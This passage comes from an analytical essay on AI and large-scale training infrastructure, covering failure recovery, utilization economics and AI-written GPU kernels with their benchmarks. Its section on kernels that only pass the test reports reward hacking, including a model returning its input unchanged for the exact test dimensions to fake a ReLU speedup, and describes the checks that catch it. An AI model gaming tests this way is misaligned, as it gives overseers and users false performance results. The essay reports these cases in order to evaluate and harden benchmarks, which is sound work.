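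Standard communication libraries don't allow this because they need a full list of participants at startup. Meta wrote a new collective operation in which CPUs decide which groups take part and GPUs move the data.

With this method, the whole job stalls for about 3 minutes per failure and runs on 11 of its 12 groups for another 7. That gives (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80% of full speed. This estimate is based on one short test and assumes two improvements that Meta hadn't yet tested at full scale. With the measured stalls, which totaled almost 5 minutes, it would be about 72%. In experiments on 256 GPUs, leaving groups out didn't visibly harm the model, even when three groups failed at once, but nobody can afford to repeat such a comparison on 100,000.

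| Run | Chips | What happens after a failure | Share of time or full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | The whole job restarts | Over 90% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | The whole job restarts, with spares ready | 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several clusters of 8,960 TPUs | The rest of the job continues | 93% |
| Meta (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | The whole job restarts | 95–97% |
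| Meta (2026) | About 100,000 GPUs | The whole job restarts | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta (2026) | About 98,000 GPUs | The rest of the job continues | 80% (estimate) |

The companies measure this share in slightly different ways, so small differences mean little.

Meta's numbers also show where scaling would have stalled. One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is one per 1.8 million GPU-minutes. If every failure stops the whole job for 10 minutes, a run on N GPUs loses a share N/180,000 of its time, and the amount of training it gets done is proportional to

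N × (1 − N/180,000)

The run's speed peaks at 90,000 GPUs, and adding more would slow it down. With partial recovery, the same calculation gives a peak at about 250,000. Both figures hold only if restart times and the failure rate per GPU stay the same, which they may not.

So scaling does depend on infrastructure engineering in one important sense. Without a new recovery method, a single run of this kind could hardly have grown past 100,000 GPUs. The new method raises that limit but doesn't remove it. The limit can be raised further, since Google's system already loses less training time per failure. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), an interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, down from 10 minutes or more, and training continued at about 97% of full speed while the broken part recovered.

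### Communication and new chips

Communication could slow scaling even if nothing ever broke. In a small demonstration in *The Life of a Token* (2026), summing gradients took about 15% of each training step with two GPUs and 24% with seven. The seven GPUs ran only 4.7 times as fast as one. In large clusters, distance adds further delay. Si and colleagues report that a message between racks at Meta takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long.

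But utilization in large runs hasn't clearly fallen with size. Llama 3's MFU dropped from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384, because the same batch was spread over more copies of the model. Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs reached about 450 TFLOP/s per H100, or about 45% of the chip's 16-bit peak, compared with 400 TFLOP/s for Llama 3. The two aren't directly comparable, because the test used a much larger model, with several trillion parameters, and larger models do more arithmetic for the data they move. The best figure here for a run of more than 10,000 GPUs is older. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with a model of 175 billion parameters.

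There may be a harder limit further off. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a three-month training run could get with the technology of the time. It finds that moving data starts to lower utilization seriously at about 10^28 operations, and that runs above about 10^31 are impossible. Each layer of a model has to wait for the one before it, and each batch has to wait for the previous update. Extra chips shorten the arithmetic in each step, but messages between chips still take a minimum time to arrive, so in a large enough run the waiting takes up the whole three months.

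The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would reach 10^28 in just under two years and 10^31 in a little over six. Better networks would allow runs at most 100 times larger, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Beyond that, training would need much bigger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. Finding out whether such models learn well is a job for AI researchers, so an AI that could do only the work of kernel and network engineers would not solve this problem.

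New chips also create work, as Meta's move to AMD showed. Meta's own MTIA 300 is a more extreme case because it has networking built into the chip package and dedicated engines for collective operations. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) presents the communication library Meta designed along with the chip. New training methods can require new software too. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a recovery system for reinforcement learning that restarts a failed trainer or generation server separately and keeps the attempts already in progress.

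A company can avoid some of this work by changing its chips less. Jouppi and colleagues, who work for Google and are promoting its design, write that the basic layout of Google's training TPUs has stayed the same for five generations, so engineers can easily reuse earlier optimizations. The general point is plausible. Over eight years, the peak performance of a whole TPU supercomputer rose by a factor of 3,600, and Google kept using the XLA compiler throughout. New engineering work evidently doesn't have to grow in proportion to computing power.

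### Human teams have kept pace so far

Conventional software took over most of the routine work of handling failures, and none of the solutions required an AI that could replace the infrastructure team. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, automation handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from people. Meta's tracing program finds the machine that has stalled a job in under five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. NVIDIA offers an automatic recovery service, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports on its use in training runs of 6,144 GPUs.

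Training has also become more reliable over several years. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the training of OPT, a Meta model that preceded Llama, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on only 992 GPUs. That is at least one interruption per 8,300 GPU-hours, compared with one per 50,700 for Llama 3. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the share of time spent on useful training in Google's largest run rose from 85% to 97% with the first Gemini models, although the run used far more chips than its predecessors.

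The remaining human work is still important. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 of the 678 interruptions involved invalid numbers or calculations that had silently gone wrong. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. ByteDance's engineers spent more than eight hours testing machines to find a GPU that made errors only with one type of data. They also restarted jobs on purpose to install improvements. Such restarts made up 17% of all incidents in Wan and colleagues' records.

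Training can't scale unless someone does this work, but AI has to do it only if companies run out of people who can. That might happen in two ways.

One argument that scaling would stall is that specialists are too scarce. Few people have ever run a job on 100,000 GPUs, and nobody can learn how on a laptop. But the number of engineers a company needs doesn't grow in step with its number of chips, because a better recovery method or a faster kernel works on every machine that runs it. Investigating strange faults may take more work as clusters grow. If seven machines in a cluster corrupt calculations, a cluster ten times as large may have 70, and spending a day on each would take 70 days of work. Companies can reduce this work by redesigning the hardware. Google's latest TPU repeats a random sample of its calculations when the relevant units would otherwise be idle, and reports any mismatch.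 This has found faulty chips that every other test missed.

The other possibility is that the systems become too complicated. A company may use chips from three manufacturers, several model designs and separate software for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, and the number of combinations can grow much faster than the staff. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes some signs of strain at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The company's services went down often, and attempts to free up computing power accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, once for over a month. But these were failures in serving a rapidly growing number of users, and they don't show that Anthropic couldn't train larger models.

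If either shortage did become serious, AI could relieve it long before AI could do the whole job. Meta's engineers already use AI agents to port code between chips, and Clark reports in *Import AI 439* that another Meta system cut the time to develop a kernel from weeks to hours. A team that gets twice as much done with AI's help can support more kinds of hardware. So even if people could no longer keep up unaided, scaling might require only AI assistance, not full automation.

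The supply of AI chips may limit scaling before infrastructure engineering does. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Leading companies can outgrow the market only for a while, by buying a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI also notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes.

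The length of frontier training runs has also grown by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI expects this to stop at around nine months, probably by about 2027, because longer runs make little economic sense. Training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year (5 / 1.4) instead of 5, unless companies added computing power faster. If they did so by using more chips, infrastructure engineers would have more failures and more communication between chips to handle.

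### What higher utilization is worth

Even if scaling doesn't depend on automation, better infrastructure could provide a lot of extra computing power. Raising MFU from 40% to 60% gives a company 1.5 times as much computation from the same chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.5 in ln 1.5 / ln 5 = 0.25 years, or three months. Epoch AI's range of four to six times a year gives 3.5 to 2.7 months.

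This gain happens only once. Afterward, the company has 1.5 times the computation it would otherwise have had, but its computing power grows no faster than before unless the engineers find another improvement, and there isn't much room for more. Even doubling MFU from 40% to 80%, about the most that the chips allow, would add only as much computation as a little over five months of growth. A run that starts at 60% could gain only about a third more computation.

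Going from 40% to 60% equals only three months of growth because computing power has been growing so quickly. At 2.5 times a year, the growth rate of chip sales, the same improvement equals more than five months. The performance that a dollar buys has grown more slowly, by about 49% a year since 2023, so by that measure the improvement equals about a year of better and cheaper chips. A company that spends $10 billion a year on training would get another $5 billion worth of computation for only the cost of the engineering.

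The gain can also disappear when a company changes its chips or models, because some of the old tuning no longer fits and engineers have to redo it. Wan and colleagues recorded rising MFU during a 10-day job on 1,000 GPUs as engineers installed faster kernels and better ways of dividing the model. If AI could do that tuning in the first days, the company would avoid a slow start after each change, though the maximum MFU would stay the same.

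### Gains that MFU doesn't cap

MFU compares a run's computing rate with the peak rate of its chips in a given number format, so it leaves out several ways to get more from the same budget.

Using lower precision raises a chip's peak speed. Google's Ironwood chip can do 2,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures utilization in 4-bit training by dividing the useful work done per second by its GPUs' 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second. Its model has 8 billion parameters and needs about 58 billion operations per token, so about 43,000 tokens per second on each GPU would count as 100%. A 4-bit run can exceed 100% because the chip does 4-bit arithmetic faster. But engineers have to show that the extra rounding doesn't harm the model, since a run that is twice as fast saves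 no time if it needs twice as much text to reach the same quality.

Reducing idle time can increase a cluster's useful output as much as raising MFU does, because that output is roughly MFU while running multiplied by the share of time the cluster spends running. Meta's estimate of that share for 100,000 GPUs rose from 44% to 80%, which means 1.8 times as much work at the same MFU, a larger gain than raising MFU from 40% to 60%. Smaller jobs that already run 97% of the time have almost nothing to gain from better recovery. Restarts can also lower MFU itself. Beam's MFU averaged 18%, compared with 21% in steady running. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes the difference to the slow period after each restart, so eliminating that period would have sped up training by about a sixth.

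More efficient inference frees up chips for other uses. Memory usually limits text generation, as the roofline shows, so MFU is a poor guide to how much faster it could get. Suppose a company uses half its chips to generate text for users and for reinforcement learning, and the other half for training. If its engineers double the speed of generation, the same amount of text needs a quarter of its chips. The company can then train on three quarters of its chips instead of half, which is again 1.5 times as many. The actual gain might be smaller, because faster and cheaper models attract more use.

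Software that runs well on other manufacturers' chips lets a company buy more of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that Meta uses AMD's chips and its own alongside NVIDIA's to reduce costs and avoid depending on one supplier. Tuning like theirs can determine whether another manufacturer's chips are worth buying. If NVIDIA can't deliver enough, a company that adds 30% more computing power from elsewhere gains about as much as it would by raising MFU from 40% to 52%. This doesn't increase the world's supply of chips, at least at first, so part of the gain may come from chips that other companies would have bought.

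These gains multiply. A company that raised MFU by a factor of 1.5, got another 1.5 from a lower-precision format and another 1.2 from less idle time would have 2.7 times as much useful computation, equal to about seven months of growth at the current rate. Human engineers would eventually have made some of these improvements anyway, so only part of the gain would be due to automation. If AI found a 1.5-fold improvement a year before people would have, the company would have 50% more computation during that year and no extra after that.

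## Can AI write fast code for accelerators?

AI can now write many kernels that run faster than specialists' versions. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 tasks for which experts had already written optimized kernels for NVIDIA's B200. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote kernels that ran on average 15% faster than the experts'. Other tests have produced much weaker results, partly because they used older models and partly because they set harder conditions.

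Kernels are also the part of infrastructure engineering where AI should do best, because testing them takes little time and few resources. An AI that couldn't write good kernels would therefore be far from replacing an infrastructure team, though being able to write them wouldn't show that it could keep a cluster running.

### How an agent writes a kernel

A model that has to produce a kernel in one reply can't see whether the code works. Most current systems therefore use an agent, a model that can run programs and read the results. It works in a loop:

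1. Write a kernel that does the same calculation as a reference program, usually in PyTorch.
2. Compile it, and fix any errors that the compiler reports.
3. Run it on random inputs and compare the output with the reference.
4. Time it, after a few warm-up runs.
5. Read a profile, the output of a measuring tool from the chip's manufacturer, to find out what is slowing the kernel down.
6. Change the code and return to step 2, keeping the new version only if it is correct and faster.

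The comparison in step 3 has to allow small differences, because a chip that adds numbers in a different order rounds them differently. A typical test accepts an output y in place of the reference value r if

|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, so a value of 2 may be off by 0.11. A kernel must pass on five sets of random inputs.

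An example from Yang and colleagues at Alibaba shows the whole loop. The kernel updates the running state in a form of attention that summarizes the earlier text instead of comparing every token with every other. Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Max at first combined ordinary PyTorch operations instead of writing a kernel. This version took about 2.8 milliseconds, about 29 times as long as the 95 microseconds that Alibaba's production kernel took.

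The researchers then gave the same model a profiler and a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents about optimization, and let it make only one kind of change at a time. The model found a kernel for the same calculation in the library and adapted it until it was correct. It tried different tile sizes, up to the limit of on-chip memory. It moved memory reads earlier, so that data would arrive before the arithmetic units needed it, and reordered the writes.

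The agent also added padding to the data's layout. On-chip memory is divided into banks, and threads that use the same bank at the same time have to take turns. Padding spreads their requests over more banks. Whenever a change made the kernel slower, the agent undid it and recorded why. The final kernel ran in about 79 microseconds, 35 times faster than the PyTorch version and 1.2 times faster than the production kernel.

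The agent started from human code rather than inventing a kernel, but human engineers also do much of their work by adapting existing kernels to new chips and shapes.

Long searches can get stuck when an agent keeps repairing one unpromising design. When this happens, Alibaba's system starts a fresh agent with the best kernel so far but hides some of the notes on earlier attempts. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a system that regularly summarizes which ideas worked and which failed, then restarts the search from that summary.

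### Searching many candidates and training on speed

An agent that improves a single kernel may miss a better design. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of working kernels instead. A model writes variations on the fastest ones, a test program measures them, and the best variations replace slower kernels in the pool. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with profiling. Its agent finds what is slowing the current kernel, several subagents write separate fixes, and the fastest correct version becomes the starting point for the next round.

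More attempts can greatly improve the result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a fast, correct kernel, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8^5). A speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and their cost. In Li and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could take up to 350 turns per kernel, at an average cost of about $24.

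Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by rewarding it for kernels that are correct and fast. *CUDA Agent* (2026) applies this to an agent that writes and revises CUDA code over many turns. This training needs many problems, so the system generates its own, from easy to hard. According to the paper, earlier models could not compete even with compilers such as torch.compile, but the trained agent could, and it often beat them.

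Search and reinforcement learning both depend on a reliable test. Suppose one candidate in a hundred cheats the timer. A search over 300 candidates has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one cheat, and will probably choose it because it looks fastest. Reinforcement learning would teach the model to cheat more often.

### Faster than what?

*KernelBench* (2025) established the usual way to test how well models write kernels. It has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, chains of operations and complete models. With one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S, the models of the time beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. The same month *KernelBench* came out, the evaluation organization METR reported an average speedup of 1.81x from KernelAgent, a system that gave models many attempts. This was an early sign that testing models with a single attempt greatly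 understates what they can do.

PyTorch's default "eager" mode, the baseline in KernelBench, is easy to beat because it runs each operation as a separate kernel, without fusion. *SOLAR* (2026) compares it with the fastest time the hardware would allow if a program fused all the operations perfectly. On average, eager mode took 4.3 times as long for single operations, 21.6 times as long for chains of operations and 54.6 times as long for complete models. Real code may never reach that limit, but a program that ran a typical complete model twice as fast as eager mode would still take about 27 times as long as the limit.

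*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness in the baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply 32-bit matrices much faster by first rounding the inputs to a shorter format called TF32. PyTorch does this only if the programmer turns it on with one line of code. The original benchmark left it off, so a model could get a large speedup just by calling NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on.

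The researchers also turned on TF32 for PyTorch and added stricter tests of correctness. With the best of five attempts on an H200, the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. None of the seven models beat PyTorch on average at any of the three levels. Turning on TF32 for PyTorch mattered more than the stricter tests. On chains of operations, it cut GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests only lowered it to 0.85.

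Developers of agent systems can reasonably object that the models in this test wrote each kernel in one turn, without seeing compiler errors, timings or profiles. The best kernels come from repeated testing and revision, which the test excluded. Even so, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks.

GPT-5.5 also did much better when the test switched to 16-bit numbers, which are closer to what large training runs use. It reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations and 1.12 times on complete models, but only 0.90 times on single operations. Matrix multiplication takes less time with 16-bit numbers, so the time a fused kernel saves on memory traffic is a larger share of the total. PyTorch already uses the fast arithmetic units in this format, so the gain doesn't come from the TF32 loophole. But GPT-5.5 solved only about 85% of the chains correctly, down from 99% before the switch.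 The baseline was still eager mode, and torch.compile would have been harder to beat.

### Kernels that only pass the test

The highest speedup for these models in the original KernelBench results was 374x, for code that skipped the computation. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. All the test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the matrix untouched if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a real ReLU kernel otherwise.

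A single result like this can distort an average. If one of 100 kernels scores 374 and the others score 1, the ordinary average is 4.7. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, is only 1.06. Genuine speedups can also produce a large gap. Zeng and colleagues' system had an ordinary average of 22.2 and a geometric mean of 2.7 on KernelBench's chains of operations, run on an A100.

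To catch such shortcuts, *KernelBench-Verified* also runs each kernel with its inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Negative inputs expose the fake ReLU. The larger inputs also catch unintentional mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed the variance of a set of numbers as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The formula is mathematically correct, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers on a computer can leave mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 when they were tripled.

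Reward hacking is common during searches. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA benchmark with 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. When they ran an agent on it, they flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking. Their test program now runs each kernel in an isolated process, fixes the chip's clock speed, clears the cache between runs and checks the code for known tricks.

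Víctor Gallego found a subtler problem in a 2026 study of kernels for Metal, Apple's system for programming GPUs. The models tuned their code to the cases that the test measured. This can be legitimate, since a company that always multiplies matrices of the same size only needs a kernel for that size. But a speedup on the measured sizes may disappear on others. AMD's benchmark AgentKernelArena (2026) therefore focuses on whether agents' optimizations generalize. *KernelBench-Verified* lets models specialize for the size of the inputs but not for their values.

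Reward hacking inflates scores, but most of the speedups that remain after stricter testing are probably legitimate. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch after both corrections. Two AI models checked the code of all 453, and the researchers reviewed the six kernels that both models had flagged, finding four real cheats. The check could have missed others.

### Measuring against the hardware and production code

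A benchmark can avoid the problem of weak baselines by comparing each kernel with the hardware's limit. If T is the kernel's time, T₀ the baseline's time and L the shortest possible time, Lin and colleagues' score is

(T₀ − L) ÷ [(T − L) + (T₀ − L)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. NVIDIA's agent reached a median score of 0.732 on B200s, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline's runtime and the limit. A fifth of the problems involve the backward pass, which most kernel benchmarks leave out even though every training step needs one.

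Yang and colleagues measured something closer to a company's actual needs. They recorded which operations took up GPU time on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and built a benchmark of 30 operations in 440 different shapes. The score weights each operation by its share of the GPU time:

score = Σ (weight of operation × shortest possible time ÷ measured time)

An operation for which the model produces no correct kernel counts as zero. The weights are very uneven. One attention operation accounts for about 36% of the total, so doubling its speed would let the same chips do about 22% more work, compared with only about 1% more for an operation with a weight of 2.5%.

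Six agents took the test on a non-NVIDIA chip. The best, GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the roofline, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%. Models did much better on operations limited by memory bandwidth than on those limited by arithmetic. Opus's median was 21% of the roofline on memory-limited operations and 0.9% on arithmetic-limited ones. The operations that use the most GPU time are mainly limited by arithmetic.

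Production kernels also fall short of the roofline, so a score of 10.7% doesn't mean that the kernels were about ten times slower than the ones companies use. Alibaba's production kernel for one attention task reached about 36%. The 79-microsecond kernel from the earlier example reached about 3%, even though it beat the production version. Its calculation is so small that starting the kernel takes up much of the time, and the roofline doesn't include that overhead.

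Opus's solutions ran at 0.99 times the speed of production kernels on the median operation, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times. These figures leave out operations for which a model produced nothing correct. They also count solutions that called PyTorch or the chip maker's kernels instead of running new code. Qwen3.7-Max's solutions were correct 85% of the time, but spent only 44% of their running time in kernels written in the required language.

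Alibaba's full system, with its profiler and library, did better. The researchers tried it with Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.7 on three operations, and all six kernels beat the production versions, by 6–31%. The evidence is limited, since they tested one shape per operation and timed each kernel in a single run. But it shows that a model's low score when working alone isn't a reliable guide to what it can do with better tools.

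### AI against expert kernels

Li and colleagues' test has the newest models and the strongest human baseline. Its 26 tasks come from training and serving systems, and the agents wrote their kernels in Triton. Scores are relative to the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote, whose score is set to 1.

| Who wrote the kernels | Correct tasks | Score alone | Score with expert advice |
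|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 (25 with advice) | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 (25 with advice) | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 26 | 2.33 | – |
| PyTorch reference | 26 | 0.056 | – |

Every model far outperformed the PyTorch reference, but only GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without advice. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were about 48 times as fast as the reference, and even Kimi K3's score was 21 times PyTorch's. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 59% and 56% of the experts' speed.

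The advice explained the experts' design but included no code. One task shows how much a good idea can be worth. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, repeatedly transforms a wide matrix X with M rows and N columns. Each of its five steps computes

R = XXᵀ, P = aI + bR + cR², new X = PX

where I is the identity matrix and the numbers a, b and c differ from step to step. Done this way, every step has two multiplications involving the large matrix X. But P and R are smaller, with M rows and M columns, and the final result is just P₅P₄P₃P₂P₁X. A program can multiply the small matrices together first and apply the result to X once at the end. It doesn't need the intermediate versions of X to find the next R either, because the new R equals PRP.

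For a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the shortcut takes about 45% less arithmetic, assuming that both versions compute only half of each symmetric matrix. Opus 4.8 didn't find the shortcut by itself. Without advice, its kernel was 7.2 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 12 times as fast with advice.

Shortcuts like this also make scores based on hardware limits less reliable. The limit is calculated from the arithmetic in the reference program, so a kernel with a better algorithm can run faster than the limit. Some of the Muon kernels did, and Li and colleagues dropped NVIDIA's scoring formula because it gave values above 1 or below 0.

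With the advice, Opus 4.8 roughly matched the experts. This means that much of its shortfall without advice came from not knowing good designs rather than from being unable to implement them. The scores with advice are more relevant to a company that keeps its kernel engineers, since the engineers can supply the ideas. Replacing the engineers would require good results without advice, which only GPT-6 Astra achieved.

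GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts may overstate its advantage in practice. The experts' code for each task had to handle all the sizes in the test, and experts usually write for a wider range of uses, whereas the agents knew the sizes in advance and could specialize. Many of the original kernels are also in public projects such as FlashAttention and vLLM, so the models may have seen them in training. But GPT-6 Astra had no human help and beat code that companies rely on. It also scored twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

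The main results so far differ in nearly everything that affects a score:

| Test | Chip | Compared with | Attempts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelBench* | L40S | PyTorch in eager mode | One | Faster on under 20% of tasks (average of models) |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | H200 | PyTorch with TF32 | Best of five | 0.88 times the speed (GPT-5.5) |
| Lin and colleagues | B200 | Hardware limit | Agent search | Median score of 0.732 |
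| Yang and colleagues | Non-NVIDIA chip | Roofline, weighted by use | One agent run | 10.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Li and colleagues | B200 | Expert kernels | Up to 350 turns | 1.15 times the speed (GPT-6 Astra) |

### From a faster kernel to a faster model

A kernel can be faster on its own and still slow down the model that uses it. Zeng and colleagues describe an AI-written convolution layer for an image-recognition model that ran much faster than the original in a separate test but made the complete model slower. The new kernel was good at loading inputs from main memory, which the test required. The model didn't need this because the previous layer had just produced the inputs, and they were still in the chip's cache.

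Clearing the cache before each run guards against reward hacking by preventing a kernel from benefiting from leftover data, but it can also favor kernels that suit an empty cache. A company can avoid this bias by timing the whole model, but that takes longer and makes it harder to tell which change helped.

Some problems can also stay hidden until a kernel runs inside a full model. A kernel that reads slightly past the end of its data may work in a small test, where the neighboring memory is available, but crash in the full model. An attention kernel may speed up processing a prompt but not generating the answer.

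Zeng and colleagues' system therefore accepts a kernel only if it makes the whole model faster. Across ten language models, the system sped up workloads by an average factor of 3.9 on A100s and 7.0 on H100s, again compared with eager PyTorch. The largest gain, 33-fold, was for a small Mamba model. Hand-optimized kernels already exist for Mamba, and the system approached or beat them in some settings, so most of the 33-fold gain would have been available without AI. For Qwen3-32B, a more typical language model, the gain on an H100 was 2.6-fold. On attention alone, the system matched the expert-written FlashAttention kernels in some settings and was slower in others.

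### Replacing part of the compiler

Triton's developers have to update its compiler to use each new chip efficiently. Costa and colleagues instead used GPT-6 Astra for this chip-specific part of compilation. The model reads a Triton kernel and writes PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, without using Triton's intermediate steps. The input size, number of threads and GPU type are fixed in advance.

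On twelve common kernels and three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the AI's code ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's. The baseline was fairly strong, because the researchers had improved the Triton kernels and let Triton search for the best settings on each GPU. For simple functions such as ReLU, the two speeds were within about 1% of each other. Convolution gained the most, because the AI's code reused overlapping inputs that Triton's code loaded repeatedly. On ten kernels from recent papers, the AI's code ran at 0.97 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. The largest speedup was for a method that stores changes to a model's parameters as single bits, which the AI's code passed to the arithmetic units more directly.

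The gains were smallest for multiplying 16-bit matrices, where a speedup would help training most. This operation makes up most of the arithmetic in many training runs, and the model's code for it was about as fast as Triton code on the L40S and B200 and 17% slower on the H100. With 8-bit numbers, the model's code was 1.61 times as fast as Triton code on the H100. AI seems to help most where engineers have done the least tuning, such as for unusual operations and newer number formats. That could make new model designs practical sooner without much improving the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of a standard design.

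The headline speedup of 1.37× was the best of five FlashAttention runs on a B200, each with a budget of about $15. The lowest was 1.08× and the average was 1.24×.

Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while using the model cost up to $1.50 for most simple functions and roughly $5–12 for convolution or matrix multiplication. This cost is trivial for a heavily used kernel. Suppose a kernel costs $15 to generate and a GPU costs $3 an hour, so the kernel costs as much as five GPU-hours. If it runs 1.37 times faster than the old one, it saves 27% of the running time and pays for itself after 19 GPU-hours of use (5 / 0.27). If the kernel takes up 10% of a training run on 10,000 GPUs, it pays for itself in about a minute.

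Even doing this for thousands of input sizes, as Meta's recommendation models might require, wouldn't be very expensive. At $5–12 each, 5,000 sizes would cost $25,000–60,000. But Meta would have to test all the resulting code and repeat the process for every new type of chip.

The ability is recent. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 0.87 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. To check whether the model was recalling code it had seen, Costa and colleagues gave it randomly generated programs of about 150 lines that implemented no known algorithm, and it translated every one correctly. When a kernel named "ReLU" had comments asking for a different function, the model followed the code rather than the labels.

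A conventional compiler applies the same rules to every program, so its developers only have to find and fix each mistake once. An AI can make a new mistake in any kernel, and testing with random inputs may not reveal it. The researchers therefore used Volta, a program that tries to prove that two kernels compute the same formula for all inputs. At first, Volta didn't support many of the newest instructions. When the AI had to avoid those instructions, matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78 times.

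After the researchers extended Volta, it could verify the AI's unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. The proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding errors. The extension also increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in that code could let a wrong kernel pass. Human compiler engineers would still have work to do on verification and on the earlier stages of compilation that determine which operations to fuse.

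### Chips with little public code

Models learn programming largely from public code, and far less of it exists for accelerators than for ordinary software. A new chip or kernel language starts with almost none. An AI that can only tune familiar NVIDIA code would be least useful when a company adopts new hardware and has the most kernels to write.

Yang and colleagues tested this by requiring models to write kernels in FlyDSL, an AMD language that hardly appears in their training data, so the models had to learn it from the references provided. The stronger models did surprisingly well. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 92% and 91% of cases correctly, and their solutions spent most of their running time in FlyDSL kernels. GLM-5.1 solved only 46%, and 39% of its attempts didn't compile. The paper doesn't name the chip used, but most of the production kernels in the comparison came from AITER, AMD's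 own library.

The hardest operations combined low-precision arithmetic with another step. For one of these, an 8-bit mixture-of-experts kernel, the models solved only 22% of the cases on average. This is a significant weakness because new chips get much of their extra speed from low-precision formats.

Better documentation can make up for some of the missing training data. On the running-state kernel, Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.7 both fell back on PyTorch without Alibaba's library, but with it both wrote FlyDSL kernels that ran faster than the production version. However, the library contained a FlyDSL kernel for the same operation. A company with a completely new chip would have to write the first reference kernels itself or find a model that needs fewer examples.

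AI companies may find it easier than outside researchers do to get AI to write fast code for accelerators. They have private code for the chips they use, and manufacturers can give them documentation before a chip is released. They can also collect examples for training, as AMDKernelVault does for AMD's GPUs. Reinforcement learning needs fewer examples, because the model can learn from compiling and timing its own attempts, but it needs a working compiler and enough chips to run the tests.

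There is less evidence about Huawei's Ascend chips. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) extends KernelBench's approach to Ascend and Google's TPUs, and gives the model instructions for the platform and one example before it writes a kernel. Its original results are from July 2025, before any of the models in the other recent tests were released.

Costa and colleagues argue that their method could be especially valuable for new chips, because having an AI write kernels might cost far less than building an optimizing compiler. So far they have tried it only on NVIDIA GPUs, for which the model could consult detailed instruction documentation and had probably seen many examples in training.

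## What infrastructure work has AI done in real training and serving systems?

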